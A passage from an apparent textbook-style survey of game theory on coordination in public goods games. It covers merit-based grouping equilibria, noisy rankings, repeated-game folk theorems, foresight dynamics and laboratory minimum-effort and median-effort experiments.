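| 15 | 1.60 | 2.20 |

A player gains by giving if between 2 and 13 others give. The game has an equilibrium in which 14 players give everything and two give nothing, because each contributor gains by giving when 13 others give, while a free rider would not gain by joining the 14 who already do.

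The table assumes that players give all or nothing, but in equilibrium no one gives an intermediate amount even when players can choose one. If the highest contributors exactly filled one or more groups, each could give slightly less and keep their place. So some of them must end up in a group with lower contributors, and they must all be giving their whole budget, since otherwise each could avoid that risk by giving slightly more than the others. A player who gives less than they do, but more than nothing, could do better by giving slightly less without losing their place or, if tied for a better place, by giving slightly more to win it. Finally, fewer than s players give nothing, because otherwise one of them could secure a place beside contributors by giving a tiny amount.

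Let z be the number who give nothing. Of the n − z contributors, n − s are in groups without free riders and earn Rs. The other s − z are in the last group and earn R(s − z). A contributor who switched to zero would certainly be in the last group and would earn 1 + R(s − z − 1). It keeps contributing if

[(n − s) × Rs + (s − z) × R(s − z)]/(n − z) ≥ 1 + R(s − z − 1),

which simplifies to

z ≥ n(1 − R)/(R(n − s) + 1 − R).

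The same comparison for a free rider who considers giving shows that z can exceed this bound by at most 1. In the example the bound is 1.78, so z is 2. Since z must also be smaller than s, the bound can be at most s − 1, which means

R ≥ (n − s + 1)/(ns − s² + 1).

For 16 players in groups of four, the minimum return is 13/49, or about 0.265. With more players, it falls towards 0.25, the return above which a group gains from contributions. The number of free riders hardly depends on the size of the population. At R = 0.4 there are two, whether there are 16 players or 1,600, which is why Gunnthorsdottir and colleagues call the equilibrium near-efficient. With 16 players at this return, total welfare in equilibrium is 24.4, compared with 16 if nobody contributes and 25.6 if everybody does.

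### Why identical players act differently

When contributions are strict complements, identical players who each choose one number all give the same amount in every equilibrium where no one randomises. Here contributions are complements only up to a point, because a few contributors make giving worthwhile for others, but once 14 players give, the rest do better by giving nothing.

A high rank benefits a player only if it keeps them out of a group with lower contributors. If all 16 players give the same positive amount, a player who gives more gets no better partners, and one who gives nothing still shares a group with three contributors. It is therefore not an equilibrium for everyone to give the same positive amount. In the equilibrium with two free riders, any two of the 16 players can take that role, so there are 120 versions of it. Players disagree about which version is best because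 a free rider earns 1.8, while a contributor expects to earn 1.49.

Whether players revise one at a time or all at once can decide the outcome. If they revise one at a time and each gives everything or nothing, best responses lead from any start with at least three contributors to a state with 14 contributors. But if all 16 start by giving everything and revise simultaneously, each sees 15 others contributing and stops giving, and from then on nobody gives anything.

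### An experiment with 96 students

Gunnthorsdottir and colleagues tested the game at George Mason University in eight sessions of 12 students. Each student had 100 tokens a round for 80 rounds. Each round, the computer sorted the students into three groups of four by that round's contributions alone, then showed everyone the ranked list. R was 0.5 in four sessions and 0.3 in the other four.

| | R = 0.5, predicted | R = 0.5, observed | R = 0.3, predicted | R = 0.3, observed |
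|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution | 83.3 | 83.8 | 75.0 | 70.1 |
| Choices to give everything | 83.3% | 76.0% | 75.0% | 44.8% |
| Choices to give nothing | 16.7% | 7.1% | 25.0% | 10.9% |

Average contributions reached the predicted level by the second round and stayed near it. At R = 0.3, though, the average overstates the fit. Nearly half of all choices were intermediate amounts, which the equilibrium excludes, and in one session students contributed everything only 19% of the time.

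One likely reason is risk. At R = 0.5, a contributor who lands in the last group at the predicted equilibrium earns 100 tokens, the same as if nobody gave. At R = 0.3, that contributor earns 30. Gunnthorsdottir and colleagues suggest that students hedged against this risk. Most students also switched unpredictably between giving everything and giving nothing instead of settling into one role, even though the totals stayed steady.

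The high equilibrium may be easier to reach here than in the minimum-effort game, where one player's low effort hurts everyone. In the 16-player example, if a third player stops giving, the remaining contributors' expected payoff rises slightly, from 1.49 to 1.51, because fewer of them compete for the same 12 safe places. Contributors earn more than 1 on average as long as at least three players give.

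Gunnthorsdottir and Thorsteinsson, in *Tacit Coordination and Equilibrium Selection in a Merit-based Grouping Mechanism* (2011), repeated the R = 0.5 sessions with 48 students in Iceland. The students contributed 79.6 tokens on average, compared with 83.7 in the United States, and the gap narrowed to about one token in the last 20 rounds. None of these sessions used random groups, so the comparison with ordinary public goods games, where contributions usually decline, relies on data from other experiments.

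### When the ranking is imprecise

Real organisers often misjudge who contributed what. In *Stability and welfare of 'merit-based' group-matching mechanisms in voluntary contribution games*, Nax, Murphy and Helbing (2014) measure the precision of the ranking by a number β. The ranking is random at β = 0 and matches contributions exactly at β = 1. In between, contributors rank higher on average than free riders, and their advantage grows with β. In one version, the organiser fills the ranking from the top by a weighted draw, and a contributor is exp(β/(1−β)) times as likely as a free rider to get the next place, or about 2.7 times at β = 0.5.

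They find two critical levels of precision. Below the first, the only equilibrium is for everyone to contribute nothing. Between the two, better equilibria exist, but only the zero-contribution equilibrium is stochastically stable, meaning that only its share of the time doesn't shrink to zero as mistakes become rare. Above the second, the high-contribution equilibrium is stochastically stable instead.

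A simpler kind of imprecision makes both levels easy to calculate for n = 16, s = 4 and r = 1.6. (Here r is the factor by which a group multiplies its contributions, so R = r/s = 0.4.) Suppose the ranking is perfect with probability β and a lottery otherwise. In a lottery, giving everything costs a player 0.6 whatever the others do. The expected gain from giving is therefore

β × (gain under a perfect ranking) − 0.6 × (1 − β).

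Under a perfect ranking, the gain from giving is largest, at 0.51, when 3 or 12 others give. Even in those cases, the expected gain is positive only when β exceeds 0.54. When β is below 0.54, giving nothing is dominant in the all-or-nothing game.

The second level comes from counting mistakes as in the earlier all-or-nothing game, except that players in the model of Nax and colleagues revise one at a time. The table lists the number of mistakes needed to go from zero to the equilibrium with the most contributors, and back. At some values of β, the group can rest at equilibria in between, and each number is then the total over all stages.

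| β | Giving pays when this many others give | Mistakes on the way up | Mistakes on the way down | Stochastically stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 3, 7, 8 or 12 | 9 | 4 | Nobody gives |
| 0.65 | 3, 4, 7, 8, 11 or 12 | 7 | 6 | Nobody gives |
| 0.70 | 3, 4, 6 to 9, 11 or 12 | 5 | 8 | 13 give |
| 0.80 | 3 to 12 | 3 | 10 | 13 give |
| 1.00 | 2 to 13 | 2 | 12 | 14 give |

The switch comes at β = 0.69. At β = 0.65, an equilibrium with 13 contributors already exists and would raise total welfare from 16 to 23.8, but in the long run the group spends almost all its time with no one contributing.

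Nax and colleagues make the argument in terms of critical mass, which they define as the smallest number of players who must switch before somebody else wants to switch too. At zero, with a perfect ranking, it is 2. At the high equilibrium, their definition taken literally gives 1, because when one contributor stops, a free rider wants to start contributing. But this only swaps the two players' roles. Twelve of the 14 contributors must stop before best responses lead from the high equilibrium to zero, and the table counts mistakes in this way.

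For large populations they use replicator dynamics, in which a choice spreads when it earns more than the alternative. If p is the share of people who contribute,

dp/dt = p(1 − p) × (contributors' expected payoff − free riders' expected payoff).

Suppose groups of 16 are repeatedly drawn at random from a large population and the organiser ranks people perfectly. Contributors then earn more than free riders when p, the share who contribute, is between about 13% and 87%. If the share starts above 13%, it moves to 87%, and if it starts lower, it moves to zero. At β = 0.8, under the simpler kind of imprecision, these two thresholds are about 18% and 82%. Both equal one half when β falls to 0.63, and below that the share moves to zero unless everyone contributes at the start. Replicator dynamics don't include mistakes, so when β is above 0.63 the outcome depends on the starting share, even where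 allowing for mistakes selects a single equilibrium.

### The cost in inequality

At the high equilibrium with a perfect ranking, 12 of the 16 players earn 1.6 and the two free riders earn 1.8. The two contributors grouped with the free riders earn only 0.8, less than the 1 they would have kept if nobody had given. Before lots decide the groups, however, every player expects to earn more than 1.

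Nax and colleagues ask which equilibrium a planner would choose if the planner cared about both the total payoff and its distribution. Their welfare measure adds up each payoff raised to the power 1 − e and divides the sum by n(1 − e), where e is the planner's aversion to inequality. When e = 0, only the total matters. As e grows, the measure depends more on the lowest payoff. In this example, the planner prefers the high equilibrium as long as e is below 10.3, so only a planner extremely averse to inequality would give up gains of at least 0.6 for 14 people to spare two people a loss of 0.2.

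Some imprecision can protect the unlucky contributors. A perfect ranking always puts the two free riders in the same group. An imprecise one often separates them, and a contributor who shares a group with only one free rider earns 1.2. In a large population, the few free riders rarely share a group. Nax and colleagues therefore conclude that, if R exceeds 1/(s−1) and the population is large enough, the planner should choose the second critical level of precision and no higher, however much it dislikes inequality. This conclusion may not hold in small populations. In the 16-player example, raising β from 0.7 to 1 adds a fourteenth contributor and raises total welfare from 23.8 to 24.4.

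*Contribution-Based Grouping under Noise* (2017) recommends less precision, only the minimum needed for a high-contribution equilibrium to exist. This is good advice only if the group plays such an equilibrium whenever one exists. If mistakes determine which equilibrium the group reaches, as in the 2014 model, a group at that level of precision ends up contributing nothing.

### Noise in the laboratory

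A later experiment at ETH Zurich added random noise to contributions before ranking them. Its 192 participants played in twelve sessions of 16, in groups of four, with 20 coins a round and R = 0.5. The noise was normally distributed with a variance of 0, 3 or 20 coins squared, and a fourth condition grouped players at random. In theory, an equilibrium with 14 full contributors and two free riders exists at variances up to about 75.

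Contributions stayed close to that equilibrium at all three finite noise levels and declined in random groups. Players earned between 7 and 9 coins more per round with a ranking than without one. With a perfect ranking, full contributors landed in the bottom group through bad luck 210 times, and in only three of those cases did they give less in the next round.

The ranking also made payoffs more equal, contrary to the theory, which predicts that everyone in random groups gives nothing and earns the same. In practice some people gave and others did not, so payoffs varied more than with the ranking. The high equilibrium is also less harsh at R = 0.5 than in the example above, because an unlucky contributor earns 20 coins, the same as everyone earns when nobody gives.

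The experimenters also ran shorter sessions online with variances of 100 and 1,000, where contributing zero is the only equilibrium. Average contributions were still well above zero. But people in random groups also gave more online than in the laboratory, so the online setting may be part of the reason.

### Unequal budgets

The near-efficient equilibrium depends on ties. Each contributor accepts the risk of being placed in the last group because ties are broken at random. If budgets differ, players who give everything no longer tie. The richest can give a little less and still rank first, while the poorest contributors know that they will share a group with the free riders. *Assortative Matching with Inequality in Voluntary Contribution Games* (Duca, Helbing and Nax, 2017) shows that if every player has a different budget and can give any part of it, the only equilibrium is for everyone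 to give zero.

With only two budget levels, many players can still tie. In *Competitive Grouping and Tacit Coordination of Complex Equilibria in GBM Mechanisms*, Gunnthorsdottir, Shen and Vragov (2009) gave some participants 80 tokens and others 120. In the best equilibrium, players contribute 0, 80 or 120 tokens, and the participants' choices as a group again came close to this. Their analysis implies that, under certain assumptions, a larger gap between the two budgets makes the equilibrium more efficient.

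*Contribution-Based Grouping under Noise* shows that restricting players to giving all or nothing also restores high contributions, provided their budgets don't differ too much. Suppose the 16 players have slightly different budgets, all close to 1, and R is again 0.4. In one equilibrium, the richest 12 give everything and the poorest four give nothing. Each contributor earns about 1.6 and would expect about 1.24 after dropping out. A poor player who gave everything would rank thirteenth, share a group with three free riders and earn about 0.4. In other equilibria, only the richest four or eight give.

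No contributor shares a group with a free rider in these equilibria, so nobody is worse off than if everyone contributed nothing, and the planner has no reason to prefer an imprecise ranking. But the gains go to those who already had more. In one simulated population of 16, the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same, rises from about 0.09 for budgets to about 0.18 for final payoffs.

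## Players who look ahead

In the standard model of players who look ahead, the same group repeats a game forever, and each player values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now. The discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for more patient players. It can also represent the probability that there will be a next round.

### The folk theorem

A player's reservation value is the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can. In the file-sharing game, the worst the others can do is give nothing. The player's best response is then to give nothing too, so its reservation value is 0.

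*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) states the classic result. For any average payoffs that the game can produce and that give every player more than its reservation value, the repeated game has a Nash equilibrium with those payoffs if players are patient enough. The players follow an agreed pattern, and if one of them deviates, the others hold that player to its reservation value from then on. A patient player would lose more from this punishment than it could gain in the round when it deviates.

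The weakness of this proof is that punishing may hurt the punishers so much that they would rather not do it. A perfect equilibrium rules out such empty threats by requiring the strategies to form an equilibrium after every history. Fudenberg and Maskin prove the theorem for perfect equilibria with two players. For more players, they add a condition that makes it possible to reward those who carried out a punishment.

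James Friedman had earlier found a simpler version, in which players punish a deviation by playing a one-shot Nash equilibrium forever. This threat is always credible, but it supports only payoffs above the ones players get in that equilibrium. In file sharing, the simpler version supports the same payoffs as the later one, because the equilibrium at zero gives each player exactly the reservation value.

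### Four sharers with a future

Suppose the four file sharers, with B = 4.5, agree to give 4 units each. If anyone ever gives less, they all go back to 2 units, the high equilibrium of the one-shot game. Each earns 10.4 a round under the agreement. The best deviation is to give 3.24, which pays 10.51 once and 4 in every later round. Nobody gains by deviating if

10.4 ≥ (1 − δ) × 10.51 + δ × 4,

which holds for any δ of at least 0.018. The agreement therefore survives even if next week's payoffs count for only 2% as much as this week's. In the linear token game, the plan to give everything until someone stops needs a δ of at least 1/2, because a deviator gains 12 tokens at once and loses 12 in each later round.

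The file sharers need so little patience because a player's payoff is nearly flat around its best response. If everyone gives d, the gain from the best deviation is

(√(Bd/(1+d)) − √(1+d))².

The gain from deviating is zero at the high equilibrium of 2, and just above it grows with the square of the distance from 2. The punishment grows in proportion to that distance, so any positive discount factor supports some contribution above 2.

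| Agreed contribution | Payoff each | Payoff from the best deviation | Minimum δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.1 | 7.2 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 10.4 | 10.5 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 30.9 | 32.6 | 0.059 |
| 100 | 346 | 409 | 0.156 |

The minimum stays below 2/9 however much the sharers agree to give.

But the same reasoning supports bad agreements. If the sharers threaten to give zero instead of 2, they can keep giving 1 unit each forever, at a payoff of 1.25. With enough patience, any common contribution above 2/7 of a unit can last, and more patience doesn't rule out any outcome that was already possible. If each sharer plans to give nothing whatever happens, nobody gains by being the only one to give, so zero forever is an equilibrium at every discount factor.

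A known last round does not remove them either, although it does in the linear game. Suppose the sharers meet only twice. They agree to give 4 units in the first week, then 2 in the second if everyone kept to the agreement and nothing otherwise. Both second-week plans are one-shot equilibria, so both are credible. A deviator gains 0.11 in the first week and loses 4 in the second. Fudenberg and Maskin credit Benoit and Krishna with showing that results like the folk theorem can hold when a game with several equilibria is repeated a fixed number of times.

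Fudenberg and Maskin also consider players who suspect that someone might be irrational. Some kinds of suspected irrationality can shrink the set of equilibria in a long but finite game. But by varying the kind, they recover every outcome the folk theorem allows, even if the chance of irrationality is tiny. To predict a single outcome, a model needs some further restriction on how players move or what they know.

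### Taking turns

When all players move at once, each may give nothing only because it expects the others to give nothing. In *Asynchronous Choice in Repeated Coordination Games* (1996), Lagunoff and Matsui study two players who take turns in a pure coordination game, where both always receive the same payoff. One player can revise its choice only in odd rounds and the other only in even rounds. Lagunoff and Matsui prove that sufficiently patient players reach the best outcome in every perfect equilibrium.

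Their proof begins at the best outcome, which pays u* a round. Let v be the lowest average payoff that any equilibrium gives from there on. The player whose turn it is can stay put, which earns u* now and at least v on average afterwards. So

v ≥ (1 − δ)u* + δv,

which means that v is at least u*, and nobody ever leaves. Now suppose that only one player has made the choice that belongs to the best outcome. The other gains by matching it at once. Knowing this, a patient player at a worse outcome will accept one poor round to get things started.

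The first step requires identical payoffs. When payoffs are identical, a player who punishes the other suffers just as much, so threats that could otherwise keep a pair at a bad outcome are ineffective. The theorem extends to any finite number of players and to random revision times, provided that no two players can revise at the same moment.

Contribution games do not qualify, because each player bears its own cost. Some meet a weaker condition, common interest, which requires one outcome to be the best for every player. The all-or-nothing game meets it when full contribution is profitable, and so does the minimum-effort game. The file-sharing game usually doesn't, because each sharer wants the others to give more than it does.

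It does if Ann and Bob, whose units are worth 4.5 to each other, can give only 0 or 2. Both then earn 4 if both give. A lone giver loses 2 and the other gets nothing. For two-player games of common interest, Lagunoff and Matsui have a sufficient condition that covers this case when δ is between 1/3 and 1/2:

- Starting from zero, Ann must lose 2 for one round before Bob matches her. This is worthwhile if −2(1 − δ) + 4δ is positive, so δ must exceed 1/3.
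- Once both give, no threat should be able to make either stop. A player who continues gets 4 now and, at the very worst, −2 in every later round. One who stops gets at most 0 for two rounds and 4 after that. Continuing is better for certain if δ is below 1/2.

If the players' patience is below 1/3, a pair that starts at zero stays there. Prajit Dutta proved that the folk theorem holds again for very patient players in alternating games unless their payoffs always move together, so more patience can undo the selection of an equilibrium. The condition also fails if Ann and Bob can choose amounts close to 2, such as 1.9, because the second-best outcome then gives almost as high a payoff as the best.

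A deadline removes the need for limited patience. Calcagno, Kamada and colleagues (2013) study players who prepare their choices, revise them at separate random times, and receive a payoff only from the choices that stand at the deadline. In two-player games of common interest, the best outcome is the only equilibrium outcome. Ann can switch to 2 early because she loses nothing while she waits for Bob to follow.

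### Expectations in a large population

Matsui and Matsuyama, in *An Approach to Equilibrium Selection* (1995), replace the small group with a population so large that no individual's choice affects what others do later. Threats therefore have no role. People are rational and look ahead, but each can change their choice only at random moments. They choose based on how they expect the whole population to behave until their next chance to change.

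Suppose, for example, that groups of ten are repeatedly drawn at random from such a population to play the all-or-nothing game with a cost of 4, and that people revise their choices once a month on average. At first nobody contributes, but everyone expects each person who revises from now on to start contributing. After t months, the share of contributors will be 1 − e^(−t). The first person to revise loses 3 a round at the beginning, but may still be contributing when nearly everyone else is, and would then gain almost 6 a round.

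If people hardly discount the future, the share of contributors over the life of this first choice is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The person therefore expects 5.5 contributors on average, including themselves, and gains 1.5 by contributing, which makes the expectation self-fulfilling. If everyone instead starts out contributing and expects others to stop, the average share is again one half, so contributing is still worthwhile and nobody stops. At a cost above 5.5, the population can move away from full contribution but not from zero contribution.

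Matsui and Matsuyama prove that in games with two players and two choices, the risk-dominant equilibrium is selected in this sense as the friction becomes small. *Risk-dominance and perfect foresight dynamics in N-player games* (Kojima, 2006) extends the analysis to games with more players, including those with strategic complements. Under the threshold rule that needs five contributors out of ten, the calculation gives a dividing line of 6. In the minimum-effort game with two effort levels, it selects high effort if cN is below 1. Global games give the same predictions, and the selected equilibrium can be the one with lower welfare.

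If players discount the future heavily, the starting point matters again. At a cost of 4, the optimistic path out of zero exists only if players value a payoff one month away at more than about 37% of the same payoff now. Otherwise the early losses outweigh the later gains, and a population at either equilibrium stays there.

Selection also has a limited meaning here. At a cost of 4, a population at zero can move to full contribution, while one at full contribution cannot leave. But the population at zero can also stay there, because if everyone expects the others to stay, they will all be right. In *Fast Equilibrium Selection*, random changes in payoffs leave each player only one strategy. Completely patient players reach the risk-dominant equilibrium. For impatient players, there is a range of payoffs in which, if enough people already make a given choice, the rest must follow.

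In *Inertial Coordination Games* (2024), players learn privately and gradually about an unchanging feature of their environment, and past play affects current payoffs. They end up playing the risk-dominant action if and only if they learn slowly, meaning that the precision of their beliefs grows more slowly than the square of time.

For file sharing, the answer depends on how finely people can vary their contributions. If they can give only zero or the high equilibrium amount d, a giver earns d² when everyone else gives and loses d when nobody else does. The average of the two is positive when d exceeds 1, as it does at every B above 4, so the high equilibrium passes the test. With more choices, the test in *p-Dominance and Equilibrium Selection under Perfect Foresight Dynamics* is whether a choice is p-dominant for some p below 1/2, meaning that it is best whenever the other player makes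 the same choice with probability at least p. In the game between Ann and Bob, giving 2 units fails this test, because Ann does best by giving 1.12 if Bob is equally likely to give 0 or 2.

For games with more choices, Hofbauer and Sorger use potentials instead. They show that in symmetric two-player games with an exact potential, foresight selects the state where the potential is highest, as log-linear learning does. Oyama, Takahashi and Hofbauer develop the approach for supermodular games in *Monotone Methods for Equilibrium Selection under Perfect Foresight Dynamics*. The differential-service game is supermodular but has no exact potential, so Hofbauer and Sorger's theorem does not cover it.

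### Waiting for someone to go first

In *Dynamic coordination games* (Gale, 1995), players choose when to contribute and cannot withdraw afterwards. In a version of the all-or-nothing game, ten players can each join at any time, at a cost of 4 a round. All ten would do best if everyone joined immediately, but a player who joins alone loses 3 a round until others follow.

Gale proves that as rounds get shorter, this waiting becomes negligible and everyone joins almost immediately in every perfect equilibrium. Once four players have joined, every other player gains by joining at once. A player who sees that three have joined knows that joining will bring in all the rest. The same reasoning then applies when two, one or no players have joined. Some delay may occur at each step, but these delays and the early losses are brief when rounds are short.

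If the length of a round is fixed, long delays are possible. In one equilibrium, all ten players wait until the fifth round. Anyone who joins earlier only loses by it, because the others still wait until then. With a hundred players and benefits scaled down so that 40 must join to break even, they can all wait until round 41. That is a delay of 40 months if they can react once a month, or 40 days if daily.

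The hundred players may never join at all. A player who joined alone would lose 3.9 a round for 40 rounds before the others followed, which isn't worthwhile if δ is below 0.977. For ten players, the limit is 0.76. Shorter rounds help a given group because they raise δ, but larger groups need shorter rounds than small ones do.

Small changes in timing also matter. Gale finds that everybody contributes in the first round if players must contribute one round before they receive any benefit. The others then have time to follow before the first contributor's benefits begin, so waiting brings no advantage. Removing the first round's benefits can therefore speed up contributions.

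Gale also finds that delay is hard to avoid in a large population when benefits lag behind contributions. He considers the case when players see only how many have joined, and each attempt to join has a small chance of failing. In equilibria where having more players already joined never makes anyone worse off, nobody joins if the population is large enough. One more contributor changes the others' behavior too little to justify going first.

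Waiting can help if players interpret it as a signal. In *Coordination via delay* (Brandenburger, Jin and Zhou, 2022), players can choose a safe action at once or wait. Someone who wanted the safe action could have taken it already, so waiting suggests a plan to choose the riskier action that gives everyone a higher payoff. If players also help others whenever doing so doesn't lower their own payoff, everyone waits and then chooses the riskier action.

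### Contributions that nobody can withdraw

Suppose the four players in the linear token game can add tokens over many rounds but can't take them back, and only the final totals count. Gifts to a building fund usually work this way. If all four plan to give their 20 tokens in the first round and one gives nothing, the others can't punish that player, because they have no tokens left to withhold.

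Players who look ahead can do better by giving half of their remaining tokens each round (10, then 5, then 2.5, and so on). If anyone fails to give, everybody stops. A player who gives nothing in the first round ends with 20 + 0.4 × 30 = 32 tokens, the same as from following the full plan. A player who gives 10 in the first round and stops in the second, while the others reach 15, also ends with 32. Nobody gains by stopping, and contributions approach 20 each.

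Gale (2001), in *Monotone games with positive spillovers*, studies games of this type. Matthews (2011), in *Achievable Outcomes of Dynamic Contribution Games*, explains that Gale's main theorem characterises the outcomes players can reach when they do not discount future payoffs. These are the outcomes that can be reached by a path along which no player could ever get more by acting alone from that point on. The token plan only just meets this condition.

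The plan can also remain an equilibrium with discounting. If the game continues after each round with probability δ, and δ is above 1/2, the players can give a share 1 − 1/(2δ) of their remaining tokens each round, which is 44% at δ = 0.9. But giving nothing is still an equilibrium, because no player gains by giving alone.

Matthews proves that when players discount the future (δ below 1) and each player's payoff varies smoothly and always rises with the others' contributions, no equilibrium reaches an efficient outcome. Near an efficient outcome, the remaining joint gain is tiny compared with what each player saves by stopping. The token game avoids this problem because its players run out of tokens while further giving would still benefit the group. In *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, Lockwood and Thomas find that the efficiency loss in their two-player model disappears as players become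 very patient.

The gradual approach can be quick in real time. *Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project* studies donors who see only the total given each period. If their tastes are similar, the time available is long, and they are patient or can give often, some equilibria essentially complete the project. In some of these, the completion time shrinks to zero as the periods become shorter.

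Even without discounting, the players cannot reach every outcome that leaves each of them better off than acting alone, because a reachable outcome cannot require too much from any subgroup. Matthews gives an example in which three people each receive 2√X from a total contribution of X. The total that maximises their joint payoff is 9. If two people gave 4.5 each and the third gave nothing, the two givers would earn 1.5 each, more than the 1 that either could earn without the others. But if they stopped at 2 each, they would earn 2 each. On any path to 4.5 each, at least one of them will at some point prefer to stop.

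When a project yields no benefit until it is complete, a small amount of discounting can leave only one outcome. Suppose a project costs 10 and is worth 6 to Ann and 8 to Bob, who take turns to contribute, with Ann first. Without discounting, they can reach any division of the cost that leaves neither with a loss. Matthews reports a result by Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel that if the two discount the future but are patient enough, there is a unique equilibrium, in which Ann gives 2 and Bob gives 8, so Bob gains nothing even though he values the project more.

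In file sharing, irreversible contributions can remove the equilibrium at zero. Suppose the four sharers can never withdraw disk space and care only about their long-run payoffs. If Ann commits 4 units, each of the others gains by giving at least 1.45. Their gifts raise one another's best responses, so at least one of them gains by giving more until each has given at least 2.79. Ann then earns at least 6.05. Since any sharer could start this way, the sharers cannot stay at an outcome where everyone earns 0, or at the one-shot high equilibrium, where everyone earns 4.

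This argument needs strategic complements, so it fails in the linear token game. It also needs real commitment, but people who share files can usually delete them. Even with commitment, the argument only sets a minimum for what the sharers earn and doesn't identify a single outcome. Choi, Gale and Kariv (2008), in *Sequential equilibrium in monotone games*, object more generally that games with irreversible moves have so many equilibrium outcomes that the theory lacks predictive power.

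## Laboratory evidence

Theory leaves many outcomes open, so economists have paid people to play several rounds of games with ranked equilibria, telling them the result of each round and recording the choices they settle on.

### Minimum effort in large groups and in pairs

The best-known experiment is by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Students at Texas A&M University played the minimum-effort game with whole-number efforts from 1 to 7. In each round a player earned, in dollars,

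0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

A unit of effort costs each player half what a unit of output is worth to them, so c is 0.5 in the earlier notation. If all choose 7, each earns $1.30 a round, and if all choose 1, each earns $0.70. A player who chooses 7 while somebody else chooses 1 earns $0.10. Over a typical two-hour session, a student could earn from about $6 to $35.

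Groups of 14 to 16 played first, and learned the lowest effort after each round. Many then played again with free effort, and once more with the original cost. Some finally split into pairs. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, summarises what happened:

| Version | Players | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Effort costs 10 cents a unit | 14–16 | 72% reached the lowest effort within ten rounds |
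| Effort is free | 14–16 | 96% reached the highest effort by the fifth round |
| Effort costs 10 cents again | 14–16 | 84% reached the lowest effort within five rounds |
| Same cost, new partner each round | 2 | No clear trend |
| Same cost, same partner throughout | 2 | 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds |

Play in the large groups matched the prediction from the potential. With c = 0.5 and about 15 players, cN is between 7 and 8, far above the threshold of 1, so the lowest effort has the highest potential. When effort is free, cN is 0 and the highest effort has the highest potential.

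At this cost, a member of a group of 15 should choose 7 over 1 only if they expect each of the others to choose 7 with a probability above about 95%. In a pair, the threshold is 50%.

The return to the lowest effort is evidence against the idea that a good precedent is enough. Almost everyone had just spent several rounds at 7, and everyone still preferred that outcome, yet effort collapsed once it cost money again. But only 96% had chosen 7, and if each of 15 people chooses 7 with that probability, there is a 46% chance that at least one of them doesn't.

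If players had only chosen best responses, every group would have fallen to its lowest first-round effort within two rounds. Effort fell more slowly than that. After ten rounds, more than a quarter of the players in the first version had still not reached the lowest effort. Announcing everyone's effort, instead of only the lowest, seems to have made little difference.

Crawford finds that the results closely match the idea of evolutionary stability from biology. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, when nearly everyone uses it, it earns more than any rare alternative. High effort in a large group is not stable, because if one person switches from 7 to 1, that person earns $0.70 and all the others earn $0.10. With random pairs in a large population, high effort is stable, because most high-effort players never meet the deviator and still earn $1.30. Crawford doesn't think the students literally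 evolved, and explains their behavior mainly by their uncertainty about one another. The random pairs also fit the idea imperfectly, because they settled at neither the lowest nor the highest effort.

For pairs, cN is exactly 1, so every common effort has the same potential. This fits the random pairs, whose choices drifted, but doesn't explain why fixed pairs climbed to the highest effort. Foresight might explain it. If two partners are both at 1 and one tries 7, that player gives up $0.60 in the first round but gains $0.60 in every later round if the partner follows. With a new partner each round, someone else collects most of the benefit. Crawford thinks that only the fixed pairs used their choices to influence what others would do later, while everyone else used past rounds mainly to predict what others would do. But by the folk theorem, the fixed pairs could also have stayed at 1, so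 foresight makes their success possible without guaranteeing it.

Many later experiments have found the same contrast between pairs and larger groups.

### When the middle effort counts

In a 1991 study, the same three economists replaced the lowest effort with the median, the effort in the middle of the group's ranking. Nine players again chose efforts from 1 to 7. With M for the median and e for a player's own effort, the main version paid

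0.60 + 0.10 × M − 0.05 × (M − e)².

Every common effort is again an equilibrium, and each pays the same as in the minimum-effort game, from $0.70 at effort 1 to $1.30 at effort 7. Any theory based only on equilibrium payoffs must therefore make the same prediction for both games.

First-round medians varied from group to group. With three minor exceptions, every group converged completely within five or ten rounds to the equilibrium at its own first-round median. Goeree and Holt add that in all twelve sessions the median never changed from round to round. Groups converged this way even in a version where all the equilibria gave the same payoff.

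The median-effort groups stayed at the median of their first round, as best responses predict. If players expect the last median to recur, they all choose it, and it does recur. Mistakes rarely move the median, because once all nine players choose the same effort, five must deviate in the same direction to change it. In the minimum-effort game, a single player who chooses a lower effort by mistake lowers the minimum. The large groups in that game went to the worst equilibrium. Neither game, then, supports the claim that repeated play reaches the equilibrium with the highest welfare.

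### The cost of effort

Large groups with a cN of 0 or 7 are an easy test of the potential. Goeree and Holt chose values of cN closer to the dividing line. In each of six sessions, ten students at the University of Virginia played in random pairs for ten rounds. Each student could choose any effort from 110 to 170 and earned, in cents, the lower of the pair's two efforts minus c times their own. The cost c was 0.25 in three sessions and 0.75 in three.

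Choices at the two costs started out alike, with averages near the midpoint of 140, but had clearly separated by the fifth round. Over the last three rounds, effort averaged 159 at the low cost and 126 at the high cost, and every low-cost choice was above 140. A theory based only on equilibria or best responses predicts no difference between the two costs.

The potential correctly predicts higher effort when cN is 0.5 than when it is 1.5, but maximizing it would put everyone at 170 in the first case and 110 in the second. In two extra sessions of twenty rounds, average effort stopped moving towards these limits after the sixth or seventh round. The logit equilibrium, in which players keep making mistakes, comes closer to the observed efforts. Goeree and Holt estimated the noise μ at 7.4 from the six sessions with pairs, then used that estimate to predict behavior in new games with three players.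 In some of these, a player earned the median effort minus the cost of their own.

| Game | Cost c | Predicted average effort | Average in the last three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum, pairs | 0.25 | 154 | 159 |
| Minimum, pairs | 0.75 | 126 | 126 |
| Minimum, groups of three | 0.1 | 154 | Stuck at the maximum of 170 |
| Minimum, groups of three | 0.5 | 129 | Close to the prediction |
| Median, groups of three | 0.1 | 150 | 157 |
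| Median, groups of three | 0.4 | 140 | 136 and 138 in two sessions |
| Median, groups of three | 0.6 | 130 | 113 |

The first two rows are weak evidence because the noise estimate comes from the same sessions. The other five are real forecasts. They get the order right every time, but actual behaviour was often more extreme than forecast. In the low-cost minimum game with three players, for example, everyone reached 170 after the seventh round and the noise vanished.

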